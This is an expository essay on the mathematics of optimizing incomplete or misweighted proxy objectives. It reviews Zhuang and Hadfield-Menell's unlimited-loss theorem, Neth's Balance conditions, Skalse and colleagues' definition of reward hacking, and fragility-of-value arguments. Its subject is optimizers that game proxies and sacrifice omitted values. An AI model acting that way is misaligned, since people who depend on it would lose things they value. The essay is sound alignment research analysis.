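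The assumption that C is strictly increasing is strong because it means that lowering any attribute frees resources that could raise any other. Competition for resources, the second step of the argument, is therefore assumed for every pair of attributes. This excludes the earlier cases of the two separate budgets and the pupil who needed sleep to study.

One reviewer for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, complained that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result depended heavily on these assumptions and that a hurried reader might think the paper proved more than it did. Another reviewer rejected the whole set-up because it seemed to require an AI that could perform any task. That objection is weaker, because the optimizer only has to reach the best point of its own feasible set, which could be as small as the possible rankings on one website.

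### Omitted attributes end at their floors

Theorem 1 extends the exchange argument to any number of attributes. If the state settles to a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. Neth gives the most careful version of the proof. Since the proxy is continuous and approaches its supremum, no feasible state can score higher than the final one. If an omitted attribute, k, were still above its floor there, lowering it slightly would bring C below zero, because C is strictly increasing. Because C is also continuous, an attribute that the proxy includes could then rise slightly while the state stayed feasible. The new state would score higher than the final one, which is a contradiction.

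This proof does not involve true utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the final state may even be optimal, for example if the parents gave the untested hours very little weight.

The theorem also applies only if the state eventually settles, which may never happen. Suppose each extra unit of an attribute uses half as much of the budget as the one before. The total used then never exceeds a fixed limit. If the budget covers that limit, a proxy that counts the attribute can rise forever without the state settling.

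### A recommender with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that ranks posts or videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the squares of the four attributes can sum to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity take more effort, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers put revenue and quality into the proxy.

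The site starts with a chronological or random ranking, which gives it high diversity and well-being. Suppose it starts at (3, 3, 6, 6), the proxy is the sum of the first two attributes, and the optimizer treats the attributes within each pair alike.

| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (the starting point) | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 3.7 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
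| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At the start the squares sum to 90, so the optimizer can raise revenue and quality for a while without lowering the other two attributes. After that it has to lower them, but utility keeps rising until all four attributes equal 5, which is the best feasible state. Utility then falls, slowly at first, and drops below its starting value of 18 only when the proxy has made about nine tenths of its total gain. The last step in the table raises the proxy by 0.14 and lowers utility by almost 1.9.

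Choosing a different pair of attributes would not have helped. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plotted the result for every pair, and utility ended below its starting value each time. Starting from (3, 3, 6, 6), optimizing the sum of any two attributes gives a final utility of 14.1. Even optimizing the sum of three of the four attributes gives 17.3, slightly below the starting utility.

The loss in this example is limited, because diversity and well-being stop at zero. The example doesn't quite meet the conditions of the paper's main theorem, although the paper says it does, because a sum of squares increases with an attribute only while the attribute is positive. A diversity of −5 would use as much of the budget as a diversity of 5, so the optimizer would stop at zero even if the floor were lower. An unlimited loss requires a constraint under which the optimizer can always gain something by lowering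 the omitted attributes further.

### What a lower floor does

Neth's example has such a constraint. The two attributes are happiness, x, and beauty, y. True utility is x + y, the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy is x alone. In the best feasible state, both attributes are about 3.32 and true utility is about 6.64. Neth sets both floors at zero. The table shows what happens if only the floor of y is lowered.

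| Floor of y | Final x | Final true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 |
| −5 | 4.32 | −0.68 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

However far y falls, x stays below log₂ 20, or about 4.322. Lowering the floor from 0 to −10 therefore raises x by only about 0.07 but reduces utility from 4.25 to about −5.7. At y = 0, the optimizer gives up beauty at a rate of 19 units for each unit of happiness it gains. At y = −10, the rate is about 20,000 to one.

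Each row describes a different world with its own floor. The loss in every row is finite, but a low enough floor can make it as large as you like.

### The theorem about unlimited loss

Theorem 2 states when this happens for every incomplete proxy. It uses two definitions.

Optimization is *u-costly*, for a number u, if true utility ends up at or below u on every route that brings the proxy to its supremum. If the proxy repeatedly approaches its supremum without staying close to it, utility only has to repeatedly fall to u or below, or come arbitrarily close to u.

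The *compactness condition* holds if, for every number u, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and have utility of at least u is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Continuity already makes the set closed, so the condition only adds that it must be bounded. This means that far enough in any direction, every state either violates the resource constraint or has utility below u. Neth notes that the definition includes the resource constraint but not the floors. If it included the floors, the set would usually be bounded anyway, and the condition would rule out very little.

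According to Theorem 2, the compactness condition holds if and only if the following is true:

*For every utility level u, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy on fewer than L attributes, and every attribute k that the proxy omits, there is a number B such that optimization is u-costly whenever the floor of k is below B.*

The theorem provides B only after you pick a level of utility u, however terrible, a proxy, and an attribute that the proxy omits. No single floor works for every u. In Neth's example, utility ends below 0 if the floor of y is below about −4.3, and it ends below −100 if the floor is below about −104.3.

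Once every attribute's floor is fixed, the loss is limited, because utility can't fall below its value in the state where every attribute is at its floor. The theorem supports the claim that no single limit on the loss holds for all possible floors. The paper's introduction describes people as ending up "arbitrarily worse off", which is easy to read as a prediction about one world, but the theorem doesn't support that reading.

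The optimizer doesn't even reach that worst state, unless it is the only feasible one, because it raises the attributes in the proxy. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* has a related result for proxies that include every attribute but weigh them wrongly. Such a proxy can lead to the worst feasible state only if no other feasible state is at least as high on every attribute and higher on at least one. The worst state can meet this condition if the feasible set is shaped like a tilted rhombus, but the paper calls this shape unnatural. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's feasible set, the worst state never meets it unless it is the only state.

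Neth restates Theorem 2 with "some" omitted attribute where the original has "every", which makes the original stronger. If a proxy omits ten attributes, a low enough floor under any one of them is sufficient for the theorem's conclusion to hold, even if the law protects the other nine.

### Why the theorem is true

Suppose the compactness condition holds, and choose a utility level u, a proxy and an omitted attribute k. Consider the feasible states that have utility of at least u and meet the lower bounds on the other attributes. If there are none, utility must be below u whatever the optimizer does. Otherwise these states form a compact set, so the proxy, which is continuous, reaches a maximum value P on it.

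Now suppose the floor of k is lower than the value of k in that state. Then we can make the exchange from Theorem 1 by lowering k slightly and using the resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. The new state is feasible and scores more than P. But P was the highest score of any feasible state with utility of at least u, so every feasible state that scores more than P has utility below u. The optimizer pushes the proxy towards a supremum above P, so it must end up among those states, whatever route it takes.

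This also shows that B can be the value of k in the state that scored P. For u = 0 in Neth's example, x is about 4.32 and y is about −4.32 in that state.

For the other direction, suppose the compactness condition fails at some u. Then some attribute rises or falls without limit along an infinite sequence of feasible states, all with utility of at least u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use this sequence to construct an incomplete proxy that an optimizer can maximize without lasting harm.

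If the attribute rises without limit, the proof uses it alone as the proxy. The optimizer can visit the states in turn, so the proxy rises forever and utility keeps returning to u or more. To stay within the budget between two states, the optimizer first lowers each attribute to the smaller of its two values, then raises those that need to increase. If the attribute falls without limit, the proof omits it and defines a proxy on all the others that rises from each state in the series to the next. This half of the proof checks that the route satisfies the resource constraint but not that it stays above the floors, so it assumes the floors are low enough not to block the route.

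In another of Neth's examples, true utility is x + 2y, the resource limit is x + y ≤ 5, and the proxy is y. If the floor of x is −100, the optimizer raises y to 105, and true utility is 110. A lower floor would raise true utility further, because each unit of x given up allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much.

In the same world, though, a proxy that rewards only x would be disastrous. If y can fall no lower than −100, x would reach 105 and utility would be −95. So when the compactness condition fails, we can't be sure that every incomplete proxy is harmful, but some still can be.

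The first NeurIPS reviewer thought Theorem 2 was close to a tautology, because going arbitrarily far must do arbitrary damage unless there is a way to go that far without doing it. The criticism is partly fair, since the compactness condition assumes that extreme trade-offs are bad. But the proof shows that a strong optimizer will make those trade-offs whichever attributes the proxy includes and whichever route it takes.

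### Why diminishing returns or rising costs are enough

It can be hard to tell directly whether the compactness condition holds. Proposition 1 gives an easier test, based on how much good a unit of resource does in each place. The *sensitivity* of attribute i is

(∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ),

the gain in true utility per extra unit of attribute i, divided by the resources that the extra unit uses. It is therefore the gain from spending one more unit of resource on that attribute.

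*Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), the supplement with the paper's proofs, describes sensitivity as how much people currently care about an attribute. This is only roughly right, because sensitivity also depends on cost. For example, people may care enormously about curing a disease but gain very little from the next dollar they spend on it.

In the recommender, an attribute with value s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). The sensitivity is initially 1/6 for revenue and 1/12 for diversity, so resources moved from diversity to revenue produce twice as much utility as they did in diversity. At (7, 7, 1, 1), the sensitivities are 1/14 for revenue and 1/2 for diversity, so the same move destroys seven times as much utility as it creates.

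Proposition 1 has three conditions, which together guarantee the compactness condition:

- The sensitivity of each attribute never increases as the attribute increases, and it tends to zero.
- Utility and cost are both additively separable, which means that each is a sum of terms that depend on one attribute apiece.
- One more unit of any attribute always costs at least some fixed positive amount.

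The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research on AI safety, suggests thinking of the resource as money. As the state moves further from its starting point in a fixed direction, the third condition means that the cost would soon exceed the budget if no attribute fell. So some attributes must fall to pay for the ones that rise.

Each dollar taken from a falling attribute reduces people's utility by at least some fixed amount, because the attribute's sensitivity never decreases as it falls. The sensitivity of a rising attribute tends to zero, so each dollar added to it eventually raises utility by less than that amount. Beyond some point, every dollar moved causes a net loss of at least some fixed size. The number of dollars moved grows without limit, so the total loss does too.

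Sensitivity can tend to zero because each extra unit adds less utility than the last. Suppose true utility is −e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ, the resource limit is x + y ≤ 10, and the proxy is x. Utility is about −0.01 at the best state, (5, 5). If y cannot fall below 0, the optimizer ends at (10, 0), where utility is about −1. If y can fall to −5, it ends at (15, −5), where utility is about −148. The loss grows without limit as the floor on y is lowered, although even unlimited resources could not improve on (5, 5) by more than about 0.01, because utility is always below zero.

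Sensitivity can also tend to zero because each extra unit uses more and more of the budget. In Neth's example with happiness and beauty, every unit of x is worth the same, but each one uses twice as much of the budget as the last. That example fails the third condition, because the budget needed for a unit of y shrinks towards zero as y falls. It still satisfies the compactness condition, because neither attribute can exceed 4.33, so if their sum is at least u, neither can be below u − 4.33. Passing the test in Proposition 1 is therefore sufficient but not necessary.

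When true utility was x + 2y and the limit was x + y ≤ 5, neither kind of change occurred. The sensitivities of utility to x and y were 1 and 2 everywhere, so giving up x for y was always worthwhile.

The reviewer who complained about strict increase called additive separability an incredibly strong assumption. For example, it requires an hour of leisure to be worth the same to a healthy person as to a sick one. Neth mainly objects to the compactness condition, which excludes any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get.

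Hadfield-Menell's simpler summary is that if utility has diminishing returns and the attributes share resources, the loss from diverting resources to the proxy eventually outweighs the benefit. He considers these conditions fairly general, which he thinks fits how common overoptimization is in practice.

This is a reasonable summary of the last few trades, but we can infer little from it about the total. The school whose parents valued untested hours at a tenth of their former weight had both diminishing returns and a shared budget. Its utility peaked at about 4.49, then fell by 0.02 to 4.47 when the head teacher went too far and cut the last few minutes of discussion. The loss could be large only if the untested side of school life could get much worse than it is at zero hours.

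## Does the result hold under weaker assumptions?

Maximizing an incomplete objective can make people worse off even where the compactness condition fails, but the loss may then be modest. Whether they lose anything depends on how good their starting point was and how low the floors are. Neth reaches this weaker conclusion after arguing that the compactness condition is neither sufficient nor necessary for harm.

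### Two faults in the compactness condition

The condition is too weak because a high floor can protect people. The condition holds in Neth's example with happiness and beauty, where both floors are zero and the proxy counts only happiness. If the world starts at (2, 2), the optimizer ends at about (4.25, 0), which eliminates beauty but raises true utility from 4 to about 4.25. People would have done better if the optimizer had stopped at (4, 2), where utility is 6, but they have no reason to regret switching it on. If the world starts at (3, 3) instead, the same final state leaves them worse off, because utility falls from 6 to about 4.25. The theorem about unlimited loss doesn't distinguish these two starting points, since it guarantees a loss only when some floor is low enough.

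The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. If utility can never fall below some number m, then the states that satisfy the resource constraint and have utility of at least m are all the states that satisfy the constraint. That set is unbounded, because the condition ignores the floors and lowering an attribute never violates the constraint. Neth finds this exclusion implausible, since a proxy can surely fail people even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. He adds that utility functions without limits cause their own problems in decisions under uncertainty.

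To illustrate, he replaces x + y with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that always lies between 0 and 1:

σ(x + y) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(x + y))

The sigmoid keeps all states in the same order. The best state is still about (3.32, 3.32), with a utility of 0.999, and the optimizer still ends in the corner, at 0.986. Someone who started at (3, 3), with a utility of 0.998, still ends up worse off. But the compactness condition now fails, even though only the utility values have changed.

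With a sigmoid utility function, nobody can lose more than 1. Neth's criticism shows that harm doesn't require the compactness condition, but it doesn't show that people whose utility has a lower limit can suffer unlimited loss.

### Balance instead of compactness

Neth proposes two replacements. The first, *Minimal Balance*, requires at least one attribute omitted from the proxy to be above its floor in every feasible state that maximizes true utility.

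By Theorem 1, if the state settles, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. Under Minimal Balance, no best state has every omitted attribute at its floor, so the optimizer's final state is not a best state.

Neth supports the condition by comparing attributes to people bargaining over a fixed stock of resources. A proxy is like a deal made by only some of them, and a good deal would hardly leave everyone who was absent with nothing. The condition can fail even when the compactness condition holds. In one of his examples, true utility is x + 2y, the resource limit is 2ˣ⁺³ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, neither attribute can fall below zero, and the proxy is y. Raising x uses a lot of the resource and adds little utility, so the best state has x at zero, and maximizing the incomplete proxy produces that state.

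An optimizer can fall short of the best state and still improve on the starting point. This happened in the world that started at (2, 2), which satisfies Minimal Balance. Neth's second condition, *Actual Balance*, therefore refers to the starting point. It requires that some omitted attribute starts above its floor, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the starting state.

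Theorem 1 again implies that the final state has every omitted attribute at its floor, including this one, so the final state is worse than the start. Because true utility is continuous, it must drop below its starting value at some point and stay below it. Actual Balance also implies Minimal Balance, since a best state is at least as good as the start and so can't have this attribute at its floor.

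Both conditions depend only on how states are ranked, so they give the same result for x + y as for the sigmoid. Nobody has to decide how many units of utility separate two states.

The original school satisfies Actual Balance, because it starts at 6.0 and can reach at most 4.5 with no untested hours. If the law reserves four hours a week for art and discussion, the condition fails, because 16 tested hours and 4 untested ones are exactly as good as the start. In the happiness example, starting from (3, 3), the condition holds if the floor of beauty is below 2 and fails if it is 2. So Actual Balance still has the dependence on floors that Neth criticized. It requires the floors to be low enough that the loss from reaching one outweighs any gain in the proxy.

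Neth defends that claim by suggesting that the world is already somewhat well-rounded and that there is usually some reason for the way things are. This is more convincing for a decent school than for a famine. A relief agency that maximized calories delivered might neglect taste, variety and local farming entirely and still leave people far better off. Actual Balance also comes close to assuming its conclusion, since its second half is the claim that people will be worse off in the kind of state that Theorem 1 predicts. But we can check it for a particular case by asking whether the worst tolerable level of an omitted attribute would outweigh every possible gain elsewhere.

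### How much people lose, and when

Neth defines two measures of the damage. *Ideal proxy loss* is the utility of the best feasible state minus the utility of the optimizer's final state. *Actual proxy loss* is the utility of the starting state minus the utility of the final state. Ideal proxy loss is always at least as large as actual proxy loss. Minimal Balance makes ideal proxy loss positive, and Actual Balance makes actual proxy loss positive. The table applies both to earlier examples, with all floors at zero.

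| Case | Start | Best | Final | Ideal proxy loss | Actual proxy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School | 6.00 | 6.32 | 4.47 | 1.85 | 1.53 |
| School, untested hours given a tenth of the weight | 2.40 | 4.49 | 4.47 | 0.02 | −2.07 |
| Happiness and beauty, from (3, 3) | 6.00 | 6.64 | 4.25 | 2.40 | 1.75 |
| Happiness and beauty, from (2, 2) | 4.00 | 6.64 | 4.25 | 2.40 | −0.25 |

A negative actual loss is a gain.

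Ideal proxy loss can also be used to decide whether better measurement is worthwhile. Finding out what people truly value takes time and money, and Neth points out that it is worth doing only if the utility given up is no greater than the ideal loss. The parents in the first row should be willing to give up as much as 1.85 units of utility for a complete objective, while those in the second row should be willing to give up very little. Unlike the Balance conditions, this comparison requires a scale on which differences in utility are meaningful.

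All these results concern the state in which the optimizer settles, not how quickly it gets there. A head teacher who moves one hour a day from untested to tested subjects ends up in the same place as one who moves an hour every ten years. The first school falls below its starting utility within two weeks, while the second takes more than a century, by which time it will have had other head teachers and probably other exams. Neth nevertheless thinks it would be foolish to rely on dying before the failure happens.

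### Would naming every attribute be enough?

The restaurant example showed that an objective can include everything people value and still fail if the trade-offs are wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* calls such objectives *tradeoff proxies*, because they rise with every attribute in true utility, though not necessarily at the right rates.

The paper's theorem about frontier states, where no attribute can rise without another falling, also limits the damage, since no tradeoff proxy can lead to anything worse than the worst of them. To show that a proxy can lead to any chosen one, the proof constructs an objective whose contour line through the chosen state touches the feasible set nowhere else. For the school, one such objective is

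min(x − 19, y − 1) + 0.1(x + y).

The function rises with both tested and untested hours, and its maximum is at 19 tested hours and 1 untested hour. Changing the two targets moves the maximum to another point on the frontier.

In the original model, a subset proxy that settles always ends on the frontier, because the budget is fully used and raising any attribute without lowering another would exceed it. So for every bad result of omitting an attribute, some objective that includes all the attributes has the same result. Including every attribute doesn't improve the worst case, but it does mean a bad result is no longer inevitable, because a complete objective may settle somewhere sensible, whereas a subset proxy that settles must push the omitted attributes to their minimum.

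The same paper examines how accurate an objective would have to be if developers tested it against human judgements of whole states rather than of individual attributes. It defines an objective as catastrophic if expected true utility falls to its lowest possible value as the optimizer's power grows without limit, whatever method the optimizer uses.

In the finite version, people rate each state from 0 to 1, and training guarantees that the agent's ratings differ from theirs in at most a fixed share of states. If people consider no state perfect, a catastrophic agent can satisfy this guarantee whenever it allows even one wrong rating. In the example, two trains approach a railway junction with two switches. People rate three of the four settings 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and rate the fourth, which makes the trains collide, 0. An agent could agree about the first three and rate the collision 1, above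 the other three. With twenty switches there would be about a million settings, and one wrong rating among them would be enough.

If people consider some states perfect and use at least three different ratings, a catastrophic agent has to misjudge every perfect state as well as the worst one. With 1,000 states, 99 of them perfect, that means at least 100 wrong ratings. Part of this extra safety comes from the strict definition of "catastrophic". An agent that gave top marks to both a perfect state and the collision would not count, because some optimizers would choose the perfect state.

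In the continuous version, states fill a bounded space and ratings vary smoothly across it. Training guarantees that the agent's rating of a randomly sampled state is rarely far from the human rating. A catastrophic objective can satisfy this guarantee however strict it is. One such objective matches the human ratings, except that the highest are slightly lower and a spike rises to 1 at the worst state. The spike can be so thin that random samples almost never land on it, but a strong enough optimizer will find it.

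Both tests limit how often the agent is badly wrong, but a limit on how wrong it can ever be would work much better. If its rating of every state were within 0.01 of the human rating, the state it chose could be at most 0.02 worse than the best one. But developers can't establish such a limit by sampling, because they would have to rule out large errors in the states they didn't sample.

### Existence and likelihood

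Like the theorem about frontier states, the results about testing show that bad proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* acknowledges that its spiked objective isn't a natural one and that the most natural objectives that pass a strict test may well be good. Estimating the danger would require an assumption about which objectives training tends to produce. Trained models seem to favour simple functions, but that alone isn't enough for an estimate, because the probability of any particular function can be very high or very low depending on the language used to measure simplicity.

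Marklund and colleagues try to go beyond an existence result. For fixed objectives defined over outcomes rather than actions, they prove that, under their assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe unless the objective contains a lot of information about what people want. They define a catastrophe as an average result below a chosen safety threshold, which is no higher than what people could expect from an agent that knew nothing about the world or their values.

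The minimum amount of information is the product of two factors. The first grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The second is 1 divided by the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The second factor matters because any one safe outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the objective has to identify enough of them that the agent can reach at least one.

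As an invented example, suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, and people want a safe result at least half the time. The first factor is then about four bits and the second is a million, so the objective needs at least four million bits, or half a megabyte, which is a trivial amount of training data. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers. For the coding agent that runs an energy grid, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and the objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Their conclusion depends heavily on these rough estimates.

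The result also depends on assuming that values are independent, so that learning how good one outcome is gives no clue about any other. Human values are related, and anyone who knew the parents' utility for a few timetables could make a good guess about the rest. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes with equal value, but it still assumes that learning about one group reveals nothing about another. The paper has therefore shown only that catastrophe is the normal result of strong optimization when values follow no pattern from group to group.

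Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result for weaker optimizers. Under a mild condition, however little information people can convey, there is a proxy that improves on the starting point when optimized to some limited degree.

### Can a reward safely leave out terms?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) drop the assumptions about shared resources and diminishing returns. They study reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, that earns a high reward. They call two reward functions *hackable* if switching from one policy to another can raise the reward under one function while lowering it under the other, and *unhackable* otherwise.

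Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with a true reward of 1 for each clean room. If the proxy counts only the attic, the proxy and true reward are a hackable pair, because cleaning only the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms but earns less true reward. If the proxy leaves out only the kitchen, the pair is unhackable, because the kitchen adds at most 1 to the true reward, which can't reverse a proxy difference of 1 or more.

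From this, Skalse and colleagues draw a rule of thumb that omissions are harmless if everything omitted is worth less in total than any single thing included. The rule works when the included rooms have equal value, but not in general. If the attic is worth 3 and the other two rooms are worth 2 and 1.5, a proxy that omits the last room values the attic at 3 and the other two together at only 2. It therefore ranks the attic alone above the other two, which are truly worth 3.5.

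Even the safe omission becomes unsafe if the robot may act at random. Suppose it cleans the whole house with probability 5/6 and otherwise does nothing. It cleans 2.5 rooms on average, which is better than always cleaning just the attic and bedroom. But the proxy gives the random policy 1.67 and the other policy 2, so it ranks them in the wrong order.

The same trick works against almost any proxy. Take a policy that is best by both rewards and one that is worst by both, and mix them in every proportion. Any other policy matches one mixture on true reward and one on the proxy. For the robot that cleans the attic and bedroom, these mixtures use the best policy with probabilities 2/3 and 1. Whenever the two probabilities differ, a mixture halfway between them, here 5/6, scores higher than the policy on one reward and lower on the other. A proxy can avoid this only if the two probabilities match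 for every policy, which means that the two rewards rank all policies identically.

Skalse and colleagues prove that two reward functions are unhackable on the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, only if they rank every policy the same way or one of them is trivial, giving every policy the same score. Restricting the set to policies that are nearly optimal or nearly free of randomness doesn't change the result, because small random variations are enough to produce a conflict.

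The result fails for any finite list of policies in which at least two behave differently, because every true reward then has an unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. But that partner may not be a simpler version of the true reward. Skalse and colleagues define a *simplification* as a reward that treats some unequal policies as equal, never reverses a ranking, and never separates policies that are truly equal. A proxy that leaves out the kitchen is not a simplification, even when the robot can't act at random. Cleaning the attic and bedroom is truly as good as cleaning the attic and kitchen, but the proxy scores them 2 and 1, so deleting a term from a reward can add distinctions as well as remove them.

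Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of hackable is very strict. A single conflict makes a pair hackable, however small the loss and however unlikely the policies. The conflict can even come from a policy with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, such as one that has a dishwashing robot solve climate change instead of washing the dishes. An optimizer is unlikely to find that policy while learning to wash dishes, so the conflict does no harm. The theorem applies far more widely than the one about unlimited loss, but it is no reason to expect a large loss, or any loss, in a particular system.

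### Is the original result obvious?

A NeurIPS reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's 2020 paper thought it would seem obvious that, if a utility covers only some attributes, one can easily construct examples in which the user loses a lot. The reviewer added that research on adversarial examples had already shown large losses from much smaller differences.

That complaint fits an existence result, but the theorem about unlimited loss covers every incomplete proxy in the model, so constructing examples could not prove it. The complaint applies better to Theorem 1, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call "not surprising".

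One reviewer restated each theorem in a sentence of plain prose and was torn over whether being able to do so counted for or against the paper. Another praised the paper for turning Russell's informal remark into a general set of conditions. The second judgement has held up better, because stating the conditions allowed others to criticize them. Russell's remark mentions neither a floor nor a lower limit on utility. Neth examined a written condition and found cases where a floor protects people and a lower limit on utility makes the theorem inapplicable.

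## How much is lost if values can or cannot replace one another?

When an optimizer removes one of the things people value, people may lose almost nothing or almost everything, depending on whether the other things they value can replace it. Neth's Balance conditions imply that people lose something, but don't determine how much.

Two values are *substitutes* if more of one makes up for less of the other, as an extra train can make up for a cancelled bus. They are *complements* if each is worth little without the other, like a left shoe and a right shoe.

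### Four values and one budget

Economists often cover the whole range between these extremes with one formula, the constant-elasticity utility function. For four equally weighted values, it is

U = [(x₁^ρ + x₂^ρ + x₃^ρ + x₄^ρ) ÷ 4]^(1/ρ)

Each x is the amount of one value. The exponent ρ, which is normally at most 1, sets how well the values replace one another. At ρ = 1, utility is the ordinary average, so a unit of any value can replace a unit of any other. As ρ approaches 0, utility approaches the geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the four amounts multiplied together. As ρ approaches negative infinity, utility approaches the smallest of the four amounts, so only the scarcest value affects it.

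The elasticity in the name is 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). It is roughly the percentage by which people would change the ratio of two values if the rate at which they could trade one for the other changed by 1%.

Suppose there are 100 units of resource, and each can produce one unit of any of the four values. Splitting the resource equally gives 25 units of each value and a utility of 25, which is the maximum for every ρ in the table. Now suppose the proxy omits the fourth value, and the optimizer divides whatever resource it can take equally among the other three.

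| ρ | Elasticity | Utility if the omitted value falls to 0 | Falls to 1 | Falls to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect substitutes) | infinite | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 18.75 | 20.8 | 24.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 13.8 | 22.8 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 3.7 | 20 |
| −∞ (perfect complements) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

Doubling all four amounts doubles utility, so we can express these utilities as amounts of resources. A balanced world with 55 units would also have a utility of 13.8, so the omission has in effect wasted 45% of the budget. At ρ = −1, with the same floor of 1, it has wasted 85%.

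When ρ is zero or below, the complete loss of any one value destroys all utility, however many others there are. When ρ is above zero, the loss of utility depends on the number of values. At ρ = 0.5, omitting one value out of four reduces utility by a quarter, while omitting one out of twenty reduces it by a twentieth.

A modest floor helps most when values are complements. At ρ = −1, raising the floor from 1 to 10 increases utility from 3.7 to 20. When only one unit of the omitted value remains, spending slightly more resources on it would add 33 times as much utility as spending the same amount elsewhere if ρ is 0, and 1,089 times as much if ρ is −1.

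### What a wrong weight costs

An optimizer can also underrate a value without ignoring it. For the geometric mean (ρ = 0), the resulting loss has an exact formula.

Taking the logarithm of the geometric mean turns it into a sum without changing the ranking of states. Let true utility be the sum of cⱼ log xⱼ, where cⱼ is the importance of value j, and let C be the sum of the cⱼ. If fⱼ is the share of the budget spent on value j, then log xⱼ equals log fⱼ plus a constant that depends on the budget and prices, so the optimizer has only the shares to choose.

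At the best split, moving a little money between any two values changes nothing, so cⱼ ÷ fⱼ must be the same for all of them. Since the shares add up to 1, each fⱼ equals cⱼ ÷ C, the true weight wⱼ. An optimizer that assumes the weights are vⱼ will by the same reasoning spend the shares vⱼ. Subtracting the utility it achieves from the best possible utility gives

Loss = C × Σ wⱼ log(wⱼ ÷ vⱼ)

The sum is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of the assumed weights from the true ones, a standard measure in information theory of how much two sets of proportions differ. It is zero only if the two sets are identical, and it grows without limit if some assumed weight vⱼ approaches zero while the true weight wⱼ does not.

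In the next table, four values each have a true weight of 25%. The optimizer underrates one of them and gives the other three equal weight. The last column converts the divergence D into the fraction of the budget wasted, 1 − e^(−D).

| Assumed weight of the fourth value | Divergence | Share of budget wasted |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 12.5% | 0.06 | 6% |
| 1% | 0.60 | 45% |
| 0.01% | 1.74 | 82% |
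| 0 | infinite | 100% |

Halving a weight does little harm, and even a weight of one in ten thousand preserves nearly a fifth of the budget's worth. Mistakes in the other direction do much less harm. If the fourth value is worthless and the optimizer gives it a quarter of the budget, it wastes only that quarter.

It therefore makes sense to include a value that may not matter. Suppose an optimizer gives the fourth value a 10% chance of mattering as much as each of the others and a 90% chance of not mattering at all. Utility is linear in the cⱼ, so an optimizer that maximizes expected utility acts on their averages and spends about 3% of the budget on the doubtful value. If the value turns out to matter, 27% of the budget is wasted, whereas all of it would have been wasted if the optimizer had spent nothing on that value. If the value doesn't matter, about 3% is wasted.

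### Is human value fragile?

Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009) argues that some human values are essential in roughly this sense. Its examples are minds with almost all human values but one. A mind without boredom would find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind that valued the feeling of friendship or discovery, but not actual friends or discoveries, would live in an experience machine it had built. A mind that placed no value on consciousness might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky says he does not know whether this is possible.

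Yudkowsky claims only that more than one omission would do this much damage, not that every omission would. *In Praise of Boredom* lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the top three values whose loss would remove most of the future's expected worth.

The boredom case works like the exchange argument. If the best experience scores 100 and the next best scores 99.9, an optimizer that counts only the quality of each moment will give up all variety for a gain of 0.1%. Yudkowsky also argues that boredom would not return by itself, because most optimizers would explore only as long as exploring helped them find better options, then repeat the best one they had found. On this view, the human wish for novelty for its own sake is a peculiarity of our evolution.

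These examples depend on readers agreeing that the resulting futures are worthless, and some people don't. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith mentions friends who are content with endless repetition of the best experiences, or with experience machines.

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, models complementary values by treating the worth of the future as a product of factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, so a world of happy, free clones could fall far short of the ideal. If there are five factors and each is a random number between 0 and 1, the average future is worth about 0.03, while a future at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48. More factors make the gap wider. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out that with hundreds of factors, an average future could be worth around 10⁻²⁰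 of a near-best one.

These ratios depend on the scale as well as on complementarity. The geometric mean of the five factors ranks futures exactly as their product does, but it gives the average future about 0.40 and the 99.9th-percentile future about 0.86, so the average future is nearly half as good as the 99.9th-percentile one. Forethought sets its scale by gambles, so a future is worth half as much as the best feasible one if it is exactly as good as an even chance of the best or extinction. Anyone who would turn down such gambles to keep a merely decent future should use a scale that rates decent futures higher than the product does.

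The shortfall in this model is also measured against the best possible future rather than the present. Forethought describes a future with a hundred billion free and happy people and very little animal suffering, and argues that it might miss most of what was possible. That future would still be an enormous improvement on the present.

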